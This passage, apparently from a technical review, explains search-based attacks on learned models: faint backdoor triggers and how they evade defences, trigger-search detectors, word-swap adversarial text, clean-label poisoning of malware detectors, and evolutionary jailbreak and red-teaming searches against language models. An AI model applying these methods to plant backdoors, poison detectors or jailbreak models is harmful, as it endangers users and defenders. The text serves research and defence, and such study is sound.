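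A faint trigger can help or hurt an attack, depending on the defence. Under ASD, LADDER kept 25.0% success, while no other attack in the comparison kept more than 4.0%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to LADDER's small changes, which they say let poisoned images pass as clean. Under MOTH, an attack called BELT still succeeded 100% of the time with a trigger norm about 13 times LADDER's. Liu and colleagues also blame LADDER's weak trigger for its failure under DBD. Minimising the norm may therefore make a trigger easier to remove. An attacker could add survival under a particular defence as another objective, but would then have to run that defence for every candidate.

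### The slope of an image's spectrum

Liu and colleagues also propose their own detector. In natural photographs, fine waves are weaker than coarse ones, and a plot of strength against frequency on logarithmic axes is roughly a straight line. The detector applies the DCT to an image, squares the coefficients, averages those at the same distance from the zero-frequency corner, and fits a line to the averages. Poisoning should change the slope of this line.

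On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the mean slope was −1.892 for clean images and −1.824 for images with LADDER's trigger. Liu and colleagues conclude that the slope is a feasible indicator of poisoned data. But the standard deviation was about 0.38 in both groups, more than five times the difference between the means, so the slope is almost useless for judging single images.

If the slopes follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images catches only about 7% of the poisoned ones. In a training set of 50,000 images with 5% poisoned, the detector would flag about 180 poisoned images and 2,400 clean ones.

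Averaging over many images helps the defender only if most of them are poisoned. The means of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images differ by about four standard errors, a clear signal. But poisoning 5% of a training set shifts its mean by only 0.0034, or about two standard errors for 50,000 images, and to detect that shift the defender would have to know the clean mean almost exactly.

### Searching for the trigger from the defender's side

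A defender who receives a finished network can search for its trigger much as an attacker would design one. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who can run a third party's model but can't see its weights, and has only a few clean images and no backdoored models for comparison. If the developer finds a trigger that makes the model assign nearly all those images to one class, they should suspect a backdoor.

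The plain attack success rate is a poor guide for the search, because a slightly better trigger usually doesn't change any labels. DeBackdoor uses a smooth version:

$$\text{cASR}=\frac1b\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}} .$$

Here $b$ is the number of images, and $\delta(x)$ is the target class's score minus the highest other score when image $x$ carries the trigger. With $\lambda=0.6$, the value Popovic and colleagues used, raising $\delta$ from −2 to −1 on every image leaves the ASR at zero but raises the cASR from 23% to 35%. (They define $\delta$ with probabilities, which would limit the cASR to 65% at this $\lambda$. They report values up to 99.9%, so they probably used raw outputs.)

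The search uses standard simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse trigger, and runs separately for each possible target class. It starts with a random trigger of a given type, such as a patch, and changes it in up to 10,000 steps, for example by moving the patch or recolouring one of its pixels. At each step it compares the old and new triggers by their cASR on 32 clean images.

Testing a candidate trigger takes far less computation in DeBackdoor than in LADDER, because the network has already learned the trigger and only has to classify 32 images. Searching for a patch took about 66 seconds per class on a CIFAR-10 network, or 11 minutes for all ten classes. If the third party provides the model through an online service that uses Blacklight, Blacklight would probably block the search because it submits the same 32 images thousands of times with small changes.

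On the 2,000 clean and backdoored networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, DeBackdoor scored every network with a blended trigger higher than every clean one. It did equally well on patch triggers except on MNIST, where its AUROC (the chance that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one) was 0.9. Some of the MNIST patches covered 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, which is enough to change the digit, so a clean network could also appear to have a trigger.

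The AUROC was also perfect on all three datasets for WaNet and LIRA, two attacks that alter each image differently. But a perfect AUROC doesn't provide a cutoff. Popovic and colleagues describe a cASR of 95% as the standard cutoff, yet the triggers they found for one kind of LIRA attack on CIFAR-10 averaged only 75.0%, compared with 15.8% for clean networks. A lower cutoff would separate these groups, but a developer with a single network has no backdoored examples to help choose one.

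Backdoors that affect only one source class were sometimes harder to find. On traffic signs, DeBackdoor detected 76% of these backdoors with blended triggers and 74% with filter triggers. FreeEagle, which has access to the model's weights, detected 76% and 84%, respectively.

DeBackdoor can find only triggers that its templates can describe or approximate. Its tests cover eight attacks, none of which is LADDER. The template for blended triggers can in principle describe LADDER's pattern, but the search would have to find a faint signal among 3,072 colour values. A template based on LADDER's own encoding would give a much smaller search space. To use one, the defender would have to suspect a frequency trigger in advance and limit its strength, because a strong enough pattern can fool a clean network too.

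## Is the same search used on text, malware and language models?

The evolutionary loop works on any input that can be varied and scored, including sentences, program files and questions to a chatbot. These inputs are discrete, so an attacker can replace a word but can't adjust it slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness. This means they can't keep the change minor by staying within a small norm. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't help much either, since deleting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

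Candidates also have to stay valid. Any list of numbers between 0 and 1 is an image, but most random strings of words aren't sentences and most random strings of bytes aren't working programs. Mutating text or programs therefore requires rules about which replacements are allowed.

### Swapping one word

An early text attack came from a team that overlapped with GenAttack's. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, kept GenAttack's general scheme and replaced its random noise with a mutation made for words:

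1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. List its eight nearest neighbours in a space where synonyms lie close together, and drop any beyond a fixed distance.
3. Keep the four that fit the surrounding words best, according to a language model.
4. Query the victim with each of them, and insert the one that gives the target label the highest score.

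Take a classifier that sorts sentences from hiking diaries into "positive" and "negative". It gives "The walk was long but the view was lovely" a score of 0.20 for "negative", which is the target. Suppose the mutation picks "long", sets the maximum distance at 0.5 and keeps three words in step 3 (all the numbers are invented):

| Substitute | Distance from "long" | Result of the filters | Score for "negative" |
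|---|---|---|---|
| lengthy | 0.20 | kept | 0.27 |
| prolonged | 0.30 | kept | 0.34 |
| extended | 0.35 | kept | 0.22 |
| lasting | 0.45 | poor fit in the sentence | not tested |
| tall | 0.70 | too distant | not tested |

The new candidate is "The walk was prolonged but the view was lovely", which took three queries to produce. Crossover then builds a child by taking the word at each position from one of two parents. This works because every substitution replaces one word with one word, so the parents always have the same number of words.

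On movie reviews cut to 100 words, with at most 20% of the words changed, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the mutation greedily to a single candidate succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the difference to the population, but the two versions may have used very different numbers of queries. A greedy run can make at most 20 replacements in such a review, or about 80 queries, while a population of 60 can use almost 5,000 over the permitted 20 generations. Comparing the population with several greedy runs that used the same total number of queries would have been a better test.

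The attack succeeded less often, 70% of the time, on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences it could alter averaged nine words, and a 25% limit allows only two changes in a sentence of that length.

Twenty volunteers also read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They rated the similarity of the original and altered versions at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). That is close to the middle of the scale, though the paper calls the difference small.

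The choice of substitute words can matter as much as the search. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) ran a genetic search with three sources of substitutes. On movie reviews, against one victim model, the search changed 5.3% of the words when it used sememes (basic units of meaning that words share), and 7.6% and 9.8% with the other two sources. Sememes also led to the smallest increase in grammatical errors. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, specifies the search method, word swap and validity constraints of the 2018 attack as separate components, so a researcher can change one without changing the others.

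### Poisoning a malware detector with harmless programs

A program file is easier to break than a sentence, because one wrong byte can stop it from running. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds bytes only where they don't affect what the program does.

The attack is a clean-label backdoor. Antivirus companies keep updating their detectors with newly collected files, and the attacker contributes harmless programs, correctly labelled as harmless, that contain a trigger. The updated detector should then pass any malware that carries the same trigger. The difficulty is that a harmless program already looks harmless, so the detector has little reason to learn the trigger. RAMP therefore makes the programs look like malware first. For a harmless program $x$, a genetic algorithm searches for added bytes $\delta$ that solve

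$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f(g(x,\delta)),\ \text{harmless}\big),$$

where $f$ is the current detector, $g$ inserts the bytes without changing the program's behaviour, and $L$ is the detector's loss on the correct label. This reverses the usual evasion attack, which makes malware look harmless. During the update, the trigger is then the easiest explanation for the label. The search needs the detector's scores but not its weights.

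Xin and colleagues used 40,000 Windows files, half of them malware, and two detectors that read raw bytes. They compared a plain trigger with two versions of RAMP that insert the bytes differently. The success rates are averages over five runs:

| Detector | Share poisoned | Trigger only | RAMP, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1% | 5.5% | 73.0%, 65.4% |
| MalConv | 10% | 30.5% | 72.8%, 76.9% |
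| MalConvGCG | 1% | 9.6% | 13.7%, 13.9% |
| MalConvGCG | 10% | 26.7% | 45.6%, 37.6% |

Accuracy on clean files fell by less than half a percentage point. The gain on MalConv at 1% is large, although the standard deviation between runs was about 20 points. On MalConvGCG at 1%, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper also states that success on MalConv at 1% exceeded 90%, which is consistent with the 95.4% in its defence tests but not with the five-run averages. Combining RAMP with two more sophisticated triggers from earlier work gave success rates of 89% to 96% on MalConv at 1%. On MalConvGCG, one of those triggers worked 82.0% of the time with one version of RAMP and 1.8% with the other.

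Adding random bytes without a search gave no clear improvement, so optimising them matters. The comparison didn't include a single-candidate search with the same number of queries, so it doesn't show whether a population is needed.

Xin and colleagues did fairly light validity checks. All 2,000 files they sampled could still be read as Windows programs, but the team didn't run them. In a separate sample of 200, only 1% were flagged by five or more antivirus engines, so most files would probably still be labelled harmless.

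STRIP and fine-pruning, two of the defences that LADDER also got past, did little against RAMP. A third, which tries to isolate poisoned files by their low training loss, found none of the 320 on MalConv and 8 on MalConvGCG, and it ruined the accuracy of both detectors. The search deliberately produces files that are labelled harmless but that the current detector scores as malware, at 0.85 on average, and none of the three defences uses this obvious clue. A defender could hold back such files for inspection before the update, though some would be genuine harmless programs that the detector needs to learn from.

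*ELASTICBACK* (Sui, Qin and colleagues, 2026) evolves backdoor triggers for agent skills, which are packages of instructions that a language-model agent loads for particular tasks.

### Evolving questions for a language model

A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots, writes a response to a text called a prompt. Red-teaming means trying to make such a model fail, usually so that its developers can fix the problem. In evolutionary red-teaming, each candidate is a prompt, or a description from which another model writes one. The target model responds to the prompt, and a judge, often another LLM, scores how bad the response is.

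The score therefore depends on two models as well as the prompt, and it can vary between repeated tests because LLMs usually pick their words partly at random. The score also needs more than two possible values, because a yes-or-no score would make the search as limited as a label-only attack on images. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses a judge with a continuous score during the search and a yes-or-no judge afterwards to count failures.

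*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) shows how crossover can work on language in an ordinary test of a car's voice assistant. It represents each request as a list of features, such as the type of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating and the tone. Crossover swaps features between two requests. For example, swapping the cuisines in requests for an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 gives a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. An LLM then turns each list into a sentence. Validity rules remove impossible combinations, such as a cuisine for a garage, and a similarity check removes near-duplicates.

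Their framework uses NSGA-II, with two objectives for navigation and one for safety. It found up to 4.3 times as many failures as the baselines, and 2.5 times as many on average. The safety tests had 5,600 combinations of features. At five seconds per test, which Sorokin and colleagues assume elsewhere, testing each combination once would take under eight hours, compared with two hours for the search. Navigation had 11.7 million combinations, so testing them all would be much less practical.

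### Pareto fronts for text and prompts

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) provides a front that is known to be complete, which the image attacks lack. It applied four kinds of everyday corruption, each at six levels, to the test data of four tasks. For text, these were synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation changes. The objectives were to reduce the model's performance as much as possible and to keep the inputs close to the originals. Four corruptions at six levels give $6^4=1{,}296$ settings, few enough to test them all and find the true front.

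NSGA-II recovered the front up to 2.15 times faster than the other search methods, but it had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of all the settings, or roughly 460 to 1,160. Testing settings in random order would find the last point of a 20-point front after about 95% of them on average, so the saving at the upper end is small. Arif and colleagues also tuned the algorithm on the same four tasks, which favours it.

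For prompts, *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attacks by their hypervolume over attack success and perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so a low value suggests natural wording. The paper's method, EvoJail, had much larger hypervolumes than the other methods on Llama models, but on GPT models it beat the strongest of them in only half the tests. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe a search with four objectives and Pareto selection, but they test only attack success and report no Pareto front. They also qualify their 100% success rate, because the judge that guides the search also counts the successes.

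*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes a different conflict, between coverage, diversity and realistic wording. With a fixed amount of computation, a red team can raise coverage by relying on a few effective strategies, but its prompts become less diverse. It can also raise coverage or diversity by using phrases that real users would rarely type. According to the paper, the team can choose to prioritize coverage for discovering risks, diversity for safety training, or realistic wording for estimating how often a product will fail in practice.

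### A grid instead of a front

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know about different kinds of failure, but a Pareto front may contain only one kind. Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate of each kind. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the user divides behaviour into a grid of cells. The search keeps a new candidate only if the cell that matches its behaviour is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

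Here are six invented requests to the car assistant. The tester wants a high error score, meaning a badly wrong answer, and few spelling mistakes in the request:

| Request | Topic | Style | Error score | Spelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | restaurant | slang | 0.90 | 3 |
| Q | restaurant | slang | 0.85 | 1 |
| R | restaurant | plain | 0.60 | 0 |
| S | restaurant | plain | 0.50 | 0 |
| T | garage | slang | 0.70 | 2 |
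| U | garage | plain | 0.40 | 1 |

The Pareto front is P, Q and R. All three are about restaurants, because Q dominates both requests about garages. A grid that ranks by error score keeps these four:

| | Slang | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | P (0.90) | R (0.60) |
| Garage | T (0.70) | U (0.40) |

The grid shows the problem with garages but discards Q, which has two fewer spelling mistakes than P and causes almost as large an error. The usual measures of a grid are coverage, the share of cells filled (here 100%), and the QD-Score, the sum of the scores in those cells (here 2.60).

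Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 styles of attack, or 154 cells. Their method, QDRT, doesn't evolve prompts directly. It trains four attacker models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and stores their prompts in the grid for further training. They compared it with two evolutionary methods, Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming, and with GFlowNets, another way of training an attacker to produce varied prompts. Each cell gives the QD-Score and the coverage:

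| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

QDRT beats GFlowNets mostly by filling more cells. On Llama, the average score per filled cell is about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets. The evolutionary methods did worse, but this is weak evidence that training works better than evolution, because the two groups started from different prompts. On Llama, the evolutionary methods started from raw benchmark prompts that filled 11% of the grid, while the trained attackers started from an improved set that filled 37%.

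Coverage also depends on how the grid is defined and how prompts are assigned to its cells. When a different LLM relabelled the styles, QDRT's QD-Score on Llama fell from 102.2 to 96.2, though QDRT still ranked first. Labelled cells let defenders sort failures by type. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by strategy and encoding for this reason.

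A search can also form its groups as it runs. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) sorted prompts into "species" by similarity and chose parents by species. They tested two similarity measures, each with two grouping methods, and ran each version ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run. One grouping method compares each prompt with the best member of a species. The other links any prompts that are similar, so a chain of similar prompts can put two prompts on unrelated topics in the same species.

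The chain method had the higher median score for its 50 best prompts, 0.80 against 0.69 with one similarity measure and 0.80 against 0.63 with the other, but the 95% intervals for both differences include zero, so ten runs weren't enough to establish an advantage. A search without species had a median of 0.60.

Diversity among the best prompts fell in every version as scores rose, and having more species didn't reliably prevent it. The two chain versions tied for the highest median score, although one ended with a median of two species and the other with 55. In the top score range, the version with 55 species had 21 species covering 20 topics. The other had 70 ungrouped prompts covering seven topics, and nearly half of those prompts traced back to a single starting prompt.
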